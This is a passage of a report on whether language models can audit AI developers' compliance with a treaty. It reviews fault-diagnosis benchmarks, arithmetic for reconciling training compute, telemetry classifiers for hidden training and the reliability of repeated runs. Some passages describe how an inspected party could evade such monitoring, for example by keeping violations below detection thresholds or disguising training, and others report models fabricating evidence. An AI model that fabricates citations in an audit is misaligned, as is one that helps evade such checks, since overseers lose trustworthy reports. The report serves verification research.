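To learn whether a developer exceeded a limit, an auditor needs the records left by the running system as well as the code, because code shows only what a program can do. The closest well-studied task is root cause analysis, working out from such records which part of a system failed, when and why. In recent studies on the main benchmark for this task, the best system answered 43.9% of questions completely correctly, even though each question gave the half-hour in which the fault had occurred. Most of this evidence comes from faults in online services, not from violations that someone tried to hide.

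### Logs, metrics and traces

A log is a time-stamped list of events, such as error messages. Metrics are measurements taken at regular intervals, such as processor use or response time. A trace follows one request through the system and records how long each component took to handle it. *Beyond Microservices* (Scheinert, Becker and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers combine these records when a language model starts answering slowly. They typically notice the slowdown in a metric, check how busy the graphics processors (GPUs) were, look for errors in the logs, and use traces to see where requests were waiting.

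The records are much too large for a model to read in full. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (Gopal and Krishnan, 2026) reports that half an hour of records in the OpenRCA benchmark takes up about 2 GB. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 500 million tokens.

This matters because important entries often don't stand out. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026), a review of 145 papers, explains that the most useful events are often rare and buried among routine messages, and that message formats change as developers update their software. An auditor therefore has to search the records selectively, as it does with a large codebase, and can miss the decisive entry.

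### The OpenRCA benchmark

OpenRCA contains 335 cases from three business systems (Bank, Telecom and Market). In each case, the agent must identify some combination of the faulty component, the reason for the fault and the time it began. It picks the component and reason from fixed lists. An answer counts as correct only if every requested item is right, with the time accurate to within a minute.

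In the original agent for the OpenRCA benchmark, one part plans what to examine next, and another writes and runs Python code to examine it. They repeat this until the agent gives an answer. When the benchmark appeared in 2025, the best model using this agent solved 11.3% of the cases.

*EviRCA* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, September 2026) uses a conventional program instead of the model to search for unusual readings. The program compares each measurement with its normal range for that day and summarises the unusual ones on short "evidence cards". The model reads the cards and can request further details through a few fixed tools, but it cannot run code or open the raw records.

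In one Telecom question, the model must find the cause of a failure between 04:00 and 04:30. The program produces six cards, which show connection spikes in two databases, slow responses from two containers (packaged programs that share a machine with others), and high processor use on two machines. The model first finds that the service as a whole got worse at 04:19, which rules out the database spikes because they were over by 04:03. It then finds that one container had the largest slowdown, by a factor of 3.9, and that its processor use had been unusually high since 04:19. Another container on the same machine was working normally, so the machine was probably not at fault. The model correctly answers that the cause was a processor fault in the container with the largest slowdown.

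The table compares EviRCA with the original agent and with RCAFlow, an earlier 2026 system that turns troubleshooting documents into step-by-step workflows. The results for RCAFlow and for the original agent with GPT-5.2 come from Gopal and Krishnan, and the overall figures in those two rows are calculated from the scores on the separate systems.

| System | Model | Bank | Telecom | Market | All 335 cases |
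|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17.6% | 11.8% | 9.5% | 13.1% |
| Original agent | Qwen3.7 Plus | 22.1% | 9.8% | 6.8% | 13.4% |
| Original agent | GPT-5.2 | 27.9% | 29.4% | 14.2% | 22.1% |
| RCAFlow | DeepSeek-V3 | 40.4% | 47.1% | 34.5% | 38.8% |
| EviRCA | Qwen3.7 Plus | 47.8% | 56.9% | 28.4% | 40.6% |
| EviRCA | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.2% | 62.7% | 29.7% | 43.9% |

None of these models is among the strongest of autumn 2026. A better model helps, since GPT-5.2 solved far more cases with the original agent than the other two models did. But the design of the system made a larger difference. When both used DeepSeek V4 Pro, EviRCA solved more than three times as many cases as the original agent and used 15 to 26 times fewer tokens.

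OpenRCA cannot measure how often these systems would raise a false alarm, because every case contains a fault. EviRCA also adjusts its answer to the known number of faults. If no reading is unusual enough for a card, its program gives the model the readings that came closest. This makes sense when a fault certainly occurred, but in a treaty audit it would give the model readings to suspect even if the party had complied.

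### Evidence that the model misreads

Gopal and Krishnan observed that the original agent, running GPT-5.2, often did not examine all the available files and tended to settle on the first anomaly it found. They therefore built an agent that receives the anomalies from a program, which extracts the unusual readings from each half-hour in advance. Every version of the agent received the same readings.

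Preparing the evidence barely helped on its own. GPT-5.2 solved 79 of the 335 cases with the prepared evidence, compared with 74 in the original agent. The evidence was usually present. Of 70 cases from one of Market's two deployments, 69 had unusual readings from the faulty component, and in 65 some of these readings were close enough to the correct time to count.

Gopal and Krishnan then changed the agent's instructions while keeping the evidence fixed, and tested the changes on 78 cases from Market's other deployment. In one change, they added rules for telling faults apart. For the most successful set, a model received the correct answers to the 70 earlier cases, traced the evidence for each and turned its analysis into general rules. In another, they removed a five-step procedure for working through the evidence.

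| Rules supplied to GPT-5.2 | Solved with the five steps | Solved without them |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 of 78 (14.1%) | 22 of 78 (28.2%) |
| Written from the names of faults and metrics alone | 15 of 78 (19.2%) | not tested |
| Written by researchers with an AI assistant | 19 of 78 (24.4%) | not tested |
| Derived from the solved cases | 28 of 78 (35.9%) | 33 of 78 (42.3%) |

The gain from 11 to 28 remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, but the gains from removing the procedure did not. Nearly all the results come from single runs.

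If the procedure did harm the results, the harm came mostly from one instruction, which told the agent to prefer the component with the earliest anomaly because later anomalies may be consequences. Deleting only this instruction raised the number of solved cases from 11 to 19 and cut the median error in the estimated time from 700 seconds to 34. Gopal and Krishnan suggest that some half-hours begin with the after-effects of a previous fault, which the agent then mistakes for the cause. They have not tested this explanation directly, but the result is a good reason to test even sensible instructions for an auditor on realistic records.

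RCAFlow also depends heavily on knowledge about particular faults. Without its troubleshooting rules, it solves 40 cases instead of 130. The equivalent for a treaty auditor would be knowing how a hidden training run appears in the records, which the parties would have to learn from planted violations.

EviRCA's larger gain from prepared evidence is compatible with this, because its program has some of this knowledge built in. For example, it has a list of which faults can affect each type of resource and information on which containers share a machine. If several containers on one machine slow down together, it reports a fault in the machine. Without this step, EviRCA's score on Telecom fell by 37.3 percentage points.

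Wang and colleagues also found that most errors arose after the evidence had reached the model. Among EviRCA's failures on cases with a single fault, the faulty component was missing from the evidence in 22.5%. In 35%, the model named a component that was affected by the fault and showed stronger symptoms than the faulty one. It chose the wrong reason in 21% and misjudged how the fault had spread in 14%. The two models mostly failed on the same cases. Of the 210 cases that at least one got wrong, both got 177 wrong.

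Still, a model cannot recover what the extraction program leaves out. In 89.6% of EviRCA's failures on network faults in Market, the faulty component never reached the model. To remove noise, EviRCA's program also ignores brief spikes and small deviations from the normal range. An inspected party that had examined the auditor's software would know how to keep a violation brief or small enough for the program to ignore.

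### Fabricated evidence

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, January 2026) studied the reasoning that leads models to wrong answers. It reports the results of 48,000 runs of six open models and lists 16 types of reasoning failure, identified from a sample of 170 outputs. The models are modest in size, with 3 to 104 billion parameters, and include versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 3. Each received a list of alerts extracted in advance and could consult a map of how the system's parts depend on each other.

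GPT-5 labelled the failures in 3,073 of the transcripts. Two of the researchers reviewed 30 of the labelled transcripts, and the study reports a kappa of 0.92. On average, a transcript contained about five types of failure.

The most serious failure for an auditor is fabricated evidence, where the model cites an alert, measurement, log entry or trace that is not in the material it received. Fabrication belongs to the group of failures that was most common on average. That group also includes conclusions drawn from weak evidence, causal links with no support in the data, and explanations in which the effect comes before its cause.

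Other failures better predicted a wrong answer. A model was at least 45% less likely to find the right cause when it settled on one explanation too early, repeated itself without progress, chose evidence arbitrarily or failed to revise a claim that later evidence contradicted. These are correlations, and hard cases may cause both the bad reasoning and the wrong answer.

Fabrication is also easier to catch than most of these failures. A program inside the sealed facility could look up every log entry the auditor cites and reject the report if any of them does not exist. It could check the order of events in the same way, and Riddell and colleagues recommend automatic checks of this kind. Such a program would not detect when the auditor misreads a genuine entry, which was the more common problem in EviRCA.

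These models were often more accurate when Riddell and colleagues withheld the trace alerts. With those alerts, the models had concentrated on which component called which and overlooked other connections, such as two components running on the same machine.

The failure rates probably don't apply to current models, because these six models were weak at the task. On the Market cases from OpenRCA, the best one identified the right component and type of fault in its first answer only 3.5% of the time.

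### The newest models

In *DISTDEBUG-BENCH*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested some of the strongest current models in November. The benchmark contains 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run across many computers. The agent receives a failure report, any attached logs or error messages, and the source code from before the repair, and must name the blocks of code that caused the failure. Each model had three attempts at each bug. In the paper, a bug is "flaky" if the share of correct blocks varied substantially between attempts.

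| Model | Correct files found | Correct blocks found | Precision, blocks | Flaky bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1% | 72.6% | 46.0% | 14 of 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.5% | 71.8% | 49.0% | 19 of 120 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.2% | 70.0% | 37.3% | 23 of 120 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.7% | 50.8% | 54.5% | 26 of 120 |
| o4-mini | 64.2% | 42.1% | 37.3% | 33 of 120 |

The two best models found most of the faulty code, but more than half of the blocks they named were not part of the recorded cause. Some of the misses may be defensible. Jiang and colleagues examined 20 GPT-5.4 diagnoses that had missed every recorded block and found that four explained the failure correctly but placed the fault elsewhere in the code. However, the bugs are public, so models may remember some of them. In a test on 66 reports, answers given without access to the code included 17% to 21% of the faulty functions,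 compared with 46.7% with access.

The results depended strongly on clues in the report. Among reports with no usable error trail, the best model found 94.8% of the blocks when the report named a faulty function. When the report named no faulty code, the best model found 65.6%. An auditor looking for a concealed violation would not have a report to work from.

Only 20 of the 120 reports include logs, so the benchmark mainly tests tracing failures through code. One of those 20 concerns a failure in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of computers, where one computer's log contained the decisive error message. Both successful and failed attempts opened this log early. The successful ones searched it for the word "Exception", while the failed ones jumped to particular line numbers or searched for messages about the election of a lead computer, and found other, temporary errors.

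Jiang and colleagues call the broader problem "tunnel vision", because agents commit early to a plausible explanation and rarely abandon it. In 98 of the 124 attempts they analysed, the agent blamed one of the first two files it opened, and 71 of those attempts succeeded. In the other 26, the agent blamed a file it opened later, and only 9 succeeded. Changing course did not necessarily cause those failures, since bugs that are hard to locate would also force an agent to look further. Most of the 124 attempts used a harness that the main comparison tested only with GPT-5.2-Codex and o4-mini, so the newest models may be better at recovering from a bad start.

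### Faults in systems that run AI models

The software that runs language models can fail without an error message, which *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls a silent error. In one case, a bug in the popular program vLLM lowered the Gemma 3 model's accuracy on a standard test by nearly 30%. The program kept answering normally, and its developers spent months on wrong diagnoses.

Ekka, the researchers' system, finds such errors by comparing the suspect program with a slower one that runs the same model correctly. It works as follows:

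1. Ekka gives both programs the same prompts and saves the intermediate results from each component.
2. A language model works out which components correspond, since the two programs may divide the calculation differently.
3. The language model writes code that converts the saved results into the same format.
4. A conventional calculation measures how far the results differ and finds the earliest component after which the difference stays large.

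The last step has to allow for rounding, because programs usually run models at reduced numerical precision. Ekka therefore divides the suspect program's error by the error that rounding alone causes in the correct one. If X is the suspect program's result, Y is the correct program's result at the same reduced precision, and Z is the correct program's result at full precision, the ratio is |X − Z| / |Y − Z|. If Z is 10.00 and Y is 10.02, a suspect result of 10.03 gives a ratio of 1.5, which rounding could explain. A result of 10.40 gives a ratio of 20, which points to a bug. Ekka applies this formula to long lists of numbers and adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.

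On a benchmark of real silent errors, Ekka found the cause in 80% of cases on the first attempt and 88% within five attempts, at an average cost of about $30 per case. It also found the causes of four new errors, which the developers confirmed. These rates are much higher than those on OpenRCA, but Ekka can compare every step with a trusted run, so an auditor that has only a log could not use this method. Ekka also covers only errors in the implementation of the model and in low-level GPU code, which made up about half of the silent errors that Gu and colleagues studied.

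Methods for finding the cause of a fault can fail when the records lack the relevant measurement. Scheinert and colleagues deliberately caused faults in a GPU cluster running a language model, and tested whether 24 statistical methods, none of which used a language model, could identify the affected component. In one experiment, they cut a GPU's power limit from 300 to 150 watts. The language model produced text more slowly, but the standard readings for GPU use and memory stayed the same. One method identified the right component in all 30 tests with an overloaded processor but in only 17% of the GPU tests, the rate expected from guessing among the six components.

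A language model that read the same metrics would lack the same information. The GPU's power draw would probably have revealed the change. An auditor cannot recover a measurement that nobody took, so the parties to a treaty would have to agree before a training run begins on which readings the inspected party must record.

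## Can a model work out from the records what a training run did?

If the records are genuine and complete, as we assume for now, an auditor can calculate how much computation a training run used and compare it with the declaration. The auditor has to judge what the run was for and what the model learned, and the records give only indirect evidence of either. None of the benchmarks described so far tests whether a model can reconstruct a training run's history from its records, so their scores give no direct error rate for this task.

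### What each record can establish

A language model trains in steps. In each step it reads a batch of text, and the training program adjusts the model's weights so that it predicts such text better. The program and the computers it runs on leave several kinds of record:

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Settings | The model's size and design, the batch size, the planned number of steps, the starting checkpoint | Whether the run followed the plan |
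| Data manifest, a list of the datasets with their sizes and hashes | How many tokens were available and which files they came from | What the files contain, unless the auditor can open them |
| Loss curve | How many steps the run took, where it restarted, whether it began from a trained model | What the model learned to do |
| Throughput | How many tokens the run processed per second, and so in total | Whether they were the declared tokens |
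| Checkpoints | How many weights the model has, when the run saved them, how the model performs on tests | Why the developer trained it |
| Hardware readings | Which chips were busy, when, and how much power they drew | Which program they were running |

The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. An untrained model that chooses among 128,000 tokens can do no better than spread its guesses evenly, which gives a loss of about ln(128,000), or 11.8. If the loss of a supposedly new run starts at 2, the run almost certainly continued from a trained model. A loss that falls steadily over thousands of steps can also reveal that a job labelled "evaluation" was really training, because an evaluation leaves the weights unchanged.

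An auditing model can also check the records against each other. If each batch contains 16 million tokens and the loss curve has 937,500 steps, the run processed 15 trillion tokens, and multiplying throughput by training time should give the same total. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. A checkpoint of 280 GB would mean either that the model has twice as many weights or that the developer stored each weight in four bytes, and the settings should show which.

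### Reconciling the compute

Suppose a treaty limits the training of any model to 10²⁵ FLOP. The inspected party declares that it trained a model with 70 billion parameters (weights) on 15 trillion tokens, using 8,192 Nvidia H100 chips. The model is dense, meaning it uses every parameter for every token.

For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about twice as much again, so training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

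6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

An H100 can perform at most about 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second at the numerical precision commonly used for training. Real runs achieve only part of this because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. If utilisation is 40%, the 8,192 chips together perform about 3.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and finish the declared run in 1.94 million seconds, or 22.5 days.

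Now suppose the log shows the chips working for 45 days at the same utilisation. They performed about 12.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice the declared amount. If all the extra work went into the declared model, the developer broke the limit. Because the declared run was 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP below the limit, the developer only has to show that at least 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP of the extra work, or a little over nine of the 22.5 extra days, went to something other than training this model.

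There are several innocent explanations, and each should leave its own record:

| Explanation | What it would take to fill 22.5 days | Records that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts, in which a crashed run repeats the steps since its last checkpoint | About 1,080 crashes, if the run saves a checkpoint every hour | Step numbers that jump backwards, with error messages from the same times |
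| A failed run that the developer abandoned | One failed attempt as long as the declared run | The failed run's settings, loss curve and checkpoints |
| Evaluations | About 45 trillion tokens, three times the training data | Test results and the text the model produced |

The figure for restarts assumes that a crash forces half an hour of repeated work on average, so it would mean a crash every hour for 45 days. Time spent repairing hardware would not help explain the gap, because idle chips would lower the average utilisation. The figure for evaluations is so high because an evaluation only involves making predictions, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token instead of the 6 needed for training. Ordinary restarts and evaluations could therefore explain only a small part of the gap.

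A failed run could explain all of it. The auditor should check where the declared run started. If its loss began near 11.8, it started from an untrained model and gained nothing from the earlier attempt. If it loaded a checkpoint from the "failed" run, that run was part of the model's training and counts towards the limit.

Another explanation depends on how the treaty counts FLOP. To save memory, developers often discard some intermediate results and recalculate them later, which can raise the arithmetic from 6 to about 8 FLOP per parameter per token. If the 40% comes from hardware counters that include the repeated arithmetic, the declared run would take 30 days instead of 22.5. Even if the chips trained the same model for all 45 days, the total would be 9.45 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the standard formula, which is under the limit, though it would be over the limit at 1.26 × 10²⁵ if the treaty counts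 every operation.

A conventional program can do all this arithmetic. The language model would need to find the right numbers, and a plausible mistake can produce either a false alarm or a miss. For example, Nvidia also advertises a peak speed for the H100 that is twice as high but applies only to calculations that can skip certain zeros. An auditor that used this figure would conclude that an honest 22.5-day run had performed twice the declared work. Some models use only some of their parameters for each token. If the auditor counted all the parameters of such a model, it would overestimate the work the declared run needed, and undeclared training could fit into the difference. An auditor should therefore list every number it used and the file it came from, so that a program inside the sealed facility can check each number.

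A small run could stay hidden even if the numbers are correct. If the true utilisation was 42% and the log gives 40%, the chips performed 5% more work than the log implies. Over 22.5 days, the extra work comes to about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train a model with 7 billion parameters on 7.5 trillion tokens.

The same reasoning can cover a whole data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a registry of what its chips did. The other side checks the registry, partly by rerunning some of the declared work, and the operator then argues that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to allow a violation. In the example above, the declared run accounts for 4.4 million of the 8.8 million chip-hours the chips supplied. Scher and Thiergart consider checking by rerunning work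 difficult, because both sides would have to trust the data centre that does it.

Repeating part of a run would be stronger evidence than a model's reading of the log. Cankaya expects exact repetition to be possible, even on different hardware, if the developer records the type of chip, the exact weights, how the chips shared the work, the software versions and the batch sizes. The paper Cankaya cites in support covers running a trained model, so repeating training exactly may need more. A successful repetition would confirm that the declared calculation produced the recorded result, but someone would still have to decide whether the treaty allowed that calculation.

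### What arithmetic cannot settle

Cankaya distinguishes properties that an inspector can compute, such as the number of FLOP, from those that depend on meaning, such as what kind of data a developer trained on or what people use a model for. Total training compute gives little information about the second kind.

A developer could break a rule against training models to help design biological weapons with a run too small for any reconciliation of a 45-day log to reveal. Training the finished 70-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens of specialist biology text would take 4.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 0.007% of the original run, and the same 8,192 chips could do it in a little over two minutes.

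An auditor would have to look at the data itself. The manifest might list a dataset called "science_mix_3", and the auditor would need to open it, sample the documents and decide whether they amount to weapons training or ordinary biology. Two competent reviewers could disagree, because the boundary is partly a matter of definition. The auditor would also have to notice data that the declaration does not mention, much like the undeclared steps in research code that models often missed in *SciCoQA*.

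An auditor can test more directly whether the model gained a particular skill by running the same questions on the checkpoints from before and after a suspicious job. A jump in the score would show roughly when the model acquired the skill, whatever the developer called the dataset. It would not show that the developer intended this, since a model can improve at biology through general training. Planning documents, messages between engineers, and the tests the developer chose to run afterwards are more likely to show intent.

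### Judging a job from hardware readings

Some verification proposals would give the auditor only hardware readings, because these reveal much less about a developer's methods than its code or data would. Cankaya describes an inspector agent that Hausenloy and Li built from Claude and a harness. The agent reads a recorded trace of a chip's power use, utilisation, memory, clock speed and temperature, then returns a verdict, its confidence and the signals it relied on. In their demonstration, it judged whether a job was training or inference (running a trained model) and how large the model was. Cankaya gives neither the number of cases nor the accuracy, so this account does not establish how reliable the agent is.

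Memory and power readings can help distinguish training from inference. In a common setup, training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips store the weights, their gradients and running averages of past gradients. Inference often needs only two bytes per parameter for the weights. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that is about 1,120 GB for training and 140 GB for inference. Training chips also exchange results at the end of each step, so their power use tends to rise and fall together.

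None of these signs is conclusive. A system that answers many users at once also fills its memory, because it stores intermediate results for each conversation. A high memory reading could come from training a small model or running a large one. The agent would have to combine it with the other signs.

A conventional classifier might be better than a language model at working out from the records what a training run did. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) developed one in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that was 98.2% accurate in deciding whether a job was training. It uses standard GPU readings, without access to the model's weights, training data or settings. They also studied 20 families of methods for disguising training, on nine GPU models, over five rounds in which the monitor and the evader responded to each other.

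A classifier can have high accuracy and still detect few training jobs. If one job in a hundred were training, a classifier that never reported training would be right 99% of the time. A treaty body would need both the false-positive and false-negative rates, especially for jobs that someone had tried to disguise.

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected that it would be difficult to classify jobs by readings such as power use if a state was trying to evade detection. They thought temporary access to the code might make this feasible, because inspectors could then record correctly labelled examples of the developer's own jobs. Such examples would also help a language model, since each developer's software produces a somewhat different pattern of readings.

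### Diagnosing slow and failed runs

Engineers already use language models to investigate training runs that go wrong. AMD's *Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale* describes tools for MaxText-Slurm, an open-source system that launches training runs on the company's chips. The system stores readings from the GPUs, their host computers, the network and the training program in one database on disk, so they survive a crash. A coding agent (Cursor or Claude Code) follows a written troubleshooting procedure to trace the symptom to its cause. The agent can run commands, read files and query the database.

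An auditor could use the same kind of database and tools, for example to check whether a crash preceded each jump in the step numbers. But AMD is describing its own product, and the parties would have to test any such procedure themselves, because even a sensible-looking instruction can hurt performance. Gopal and Krishnan's agent, described earlier, solved more cases after they deleted one such instruction.

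Conventional software can also diagnose some problems. *Host-Side Telemetry for Performance Diagnosis in Cloud and HPC GPU Infrastructure* (2025) presents a program that combines readings from GPUs and their host computers to find the cause of sudden delays. It was right in 81% to 88% of cases, detected problems within five seconds and used less than 2% of the processor's time. A tool like this could help test a developer's claim that faulty hardware slowed its run.

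These systems start from a symptom, such as a crash or a delay, but an undeclared training job may not produce one. An engineer can stop after finding the faulty part, but an auditor has to establish which jobs ran, in what order and on which data, and which checkpoints connect them. An auditor could correctly explain every crash in a log and still miss that two jobs trained the same model.

### When a record is missing

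A developer might say that the extra 22.5 days went to a failed run, but no longer have that run's settings, loss curve or checkpoints. The surviving records would then be consistent with both an innocent failure and undeclared further training of the declared model.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proposes a rule for such cases. The paper is about the records of AI agents that take actions such as sending emails, but the reasoning also applies to training. Before anyone reads the records, the parties should agree on the exact policy, the actions and period it covers, the records needed and who writes them, and how to decide. The auditor then gives one of three answers:

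- *Contradicted*, if the records establish a violation.
- *Supported*, if there is evidence that the records captured every relevant action, and every action complied.
- *Undecidable* in all other cases, together with the name of the missing record.

In a treaty audit, these would correspond to "violation", "compliant" and "unsure".

In one of Zhao's constructed examples, a company's policy requires a person to approve every email with an attachment that its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, no surviving record contains an approval, but the company lost that hour of its approval log while moving data between storage systems. The correct answer for this email is "undecidable", since the lost log may have contained the approval. The loss is a separate finding about record-keeping. For another email, the log is complete and contains no approval, which proves a violation.

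By the same rule, an auditor should answer "unsure" about the alleged failed run, name the missing records (the settings, loss curve and checkpoints), and report separately that they were lost. A one-word verdict can't include these details. But if the parties agreed on a list of 16 types of record, the auditor could name one in four bits, which would reveal very little about the developer's work.

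Proving a violation takes much less evidence than proving compliance. One well-documented illegal run is enough to return "violation", but "compliant" requires records that would have revealed any illegal run. Zhao proves a simple version of this, that an auditor cannot safely call a claim true or false if the only records it reads could exist either way. A developer's own logs could look the same whether it ran no second job or ran one without logging it, so an auditor that reads only those logs should never return "compliant" on a rule against undeclared training.

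To reach that verdict, the model needs a record that the developer does not write, such as readings from a power meter that both parties installed. Digital signatures are no substitute, because they protect existing log entries but cannot reveal missing ones. Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues on logs that an agent's harness kept about itself. Checking the chain of hashes in such a log exposed none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness exposed all 28.

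The parties also have to decide what happens after an auditor answers "unsure". If nothing happens, a developer that broke the treaty has a reason to lose its records, but if "unsure" counts as a violation, a failed disk could lead to an accusation of cheating. Cankaya describes a similar problem with technical mismatches, which could come from cheating, a hardware error or a mistake in the inspection software. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree in advance on a series of increasingly detailed disclosures that ends by attributing the mismatch to error or malice. A treaty could also require developers to keep certain records. The auditor could then report missing records as a breach without claiming that an illegal run had taken place.

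Zhao did not test how reliably a language model would follow such a rule, but suggests starting with complete records that contain known violations, deleting some of the records, and counting how often the auditor correctly answers "undecidable". The models that Riddell and colleagues studied sometimes cited log entries that did not exist, so a model might also invent an explanation for a gap in the training records instead of reporting the gap.

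## Do repeated runs, several models or human checkers make a verdict more reliable?

Running an auditor again or adding a second model helps more when the extra runs make different mistakes. In a July 2026 test on 35 repositories, three runs of the best auditor together found 57% of the known flaws, compared with 50% for an average single run, because the runs mostly missed the same flaws. Executing the suspicious code gives stronger evidence of a violation than another model's opinion, but it cannot show that a codebase has no violations.

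### Why the same auditor gives different answers

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The pick can decide which folder the auditor opens or which word it searches for. Operators can make unlikely picks rarer by lowering a setting called temperature, but this does not remove the variation between runs. *Agentic Security* (2026), a paper on automated security testing, explains that if each decision has at most a 99% chance of coming out the same way twice, two runs of 200 decisions will match throughout at most about 13% of the time. Their reports can still agree, since different searches may lead to the same finding.

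In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. On tasks where a model used nearly the same tools in the same order every time, it succeeded in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% on other tasks. Differences in the inputs it gave those tools had no measurable effect on success. That may not hold for audits, because an auditor that searches for "train" in one run and "optimizer" in the next uses the same tool but may find different files. The study also used older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

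The results of security audits vary considerably between runs. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (October 2026), each model scanned the same code twice. Of the confirmed vulnerabilities a model found in either run, it found between 35% and 83% in both. One change to the harness appeared to reduce the number of vulnerabilities GPT-5.5 found by 17 in the first run and increase it by 5 in the second, so a single run can be misleading about whether a change helps.

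Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026), in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, ran five configurations of Claude five times each on ten small JavaScript programs. They work for Snyk, a security company, and used its own scanner's 44 findings as the reference list. Claude's findings that were on the list usually appeared in all five runs (134 of 158). Of the 161 findings that were not on the list, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five. Part of this difference comes from the scoring. A finding matched the list if it named the right type of flaw, but an unlisted finding counted as a repeat only if the file and line were also the same.

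A finding that recurs in every run can still be wrong. In one program, all 25 runs reported that an attacker could inject commands into a database, but the function they flagged only printed the command and returned an empty list. In another, all 25 runs reported the same type of flaw. Tal and colleagues think that finding was probably right and that Snyk's scanner had missed the flaw.

A less consistent model can still be the better auditor. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), Gemini's results varied least across three runs, but Claude's detection rate was 15% higher.

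Developers can reduce some of the variation by leaving fewer choices to the model. *OpenCodeReview* (August 2026) describes a review tool of the same name, in which fixed rules choose which files to review and what to check in each. A separate pass then checks the comments against the changed lines alone and deletes any that those lines contradict. The paper argues, citing Yagubyan, that free exploration makes reviews unstable, but it does not compare repeated reviews. It measures accuracy on AACR-Bench, the set of 1,505 checked issues described earlier. With Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found 20.0% of the issues with a precision of 33.9%. The same model in Claude Code, which explores freely, found 28.9% with a precision of 7.2%. The tool therefore made far fewer wrong or unmatched comments but found fewer of the known issues.

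### What a second and third run add

Suppose an auditor has a detection rate of 50% and a false alarm rate of 5%, and its errors in one run are independent of those in the next. The parties could turn three runs into a verdict in several ways:

| Rule for returning "violation" | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| A single run flags the case | 50% | 5% |
| At least one of three runs flags it | 87.5% | 14.3% |
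| At least two of three runs flag it | 50% | 0.7% |
| All three runs flag it | 12.5% | 0.01% |

The second row follows from the chance that all three runs miss a violation (0.5³, or 12.5%) and the chance that all three clear a compliant party (0.95³, or 85.7%). A majority vote removes most false alarms but leaves detection at 50%. The vote would detect 78% of violations if each run detected 70%, but 22% if each run detected 30%.

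If the runs always make the same mistakes, every rule in the table gives 50% and 5%. Repeated runs help if a detection rate of 50% means that the auditor has an even chance of finding each violation, but not if it means that the auditor finds the same half every time.

*Antaeus* (Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection of 35 C and C++ repositories, each with a confirmed flaw in how the program controls access or protects information. In one example, a function in the program libvirt changes a timeout without first rejecting users who have read-only access. Every line of the function is correct, so the flaw is visible only to someone who knows that similar functions in libvirt make this check.

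The Antaeus system first ranks a repository's functions by their relevance to security. It then gives the model each selected function, the definitions it depends on, and a summary of the program's users, protected resources and boundaries. The model lists the sensitive operations in the function and the conditions that would make each one safe, then reports any condition the code does not meet. Finally, a conventional program drops a report if the model has made the same one about many similar operations in the repository, since the reported behavior is probably normal for that project.

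Armillotta and colleagues ran each system three times and counted a flaw as found if any run reported it and explained it correctly. By that count, Antaeus found 20 of the 35 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, and the same number with Opus 4.8. Their results for each repository also show how often the runs agreed:

| System | Average single run | At least one of three | At least two of three | All three |
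|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antaeus, Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 20 | 18 | 14 |
| Antaeus, GPT-5.4 | 12.7 | 14 | 12 | 12 |
| Each function alone, Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.3 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Free agent with Antaeus's ranking, Claude Opus 4.7 | 6.3 | 13 | 6 | 0 |
| Free agent, Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.0 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

When Antaeus found a flaw at all, it found it in more than 85% of the runs, while every freely exploring agent did so in less than 60%. (Codex with GPT-5.4 found none.) Because Antaeus is so consistent, repeating it finds few additional flaws. Three runs with Opus 4.7 would have found about 30 of the 35 flaws if their errors had been independent, but they found only 20.

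The free agent with the ranking gained much more from repetition. Its three runs together found 13 flaws, twice as many as an average run and close to the 16 expected if the runs' errors were independent. This is probably because free agents examine only some of the functions and choose different ones each time, so another run can check functions that earlier runs skipped. Antaeus had selected the flawed function in all 35 repositories, so its misses came from misjudging code that the model had read, and the model tended to misjudge the same code again.

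With Opus 4.7, an average Antaeus run also produced 1,732 wrong reports, about 49 per repository, even after the final filter had removed a quarter of them. With GPT-5.4, it produced 3,606. Some of these reports may describe real flaws that nobody has recorded. An average run found about one confirmed flaw for every 100 reports. Armillotta and colleagues give one for every 87, but they divide the flaws found in three runs by the reports from one. Every repository received at least one wrong report, so a rule that any finding means "violation" would have flagged all 35 even without the known flaws.

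### Panels of different models

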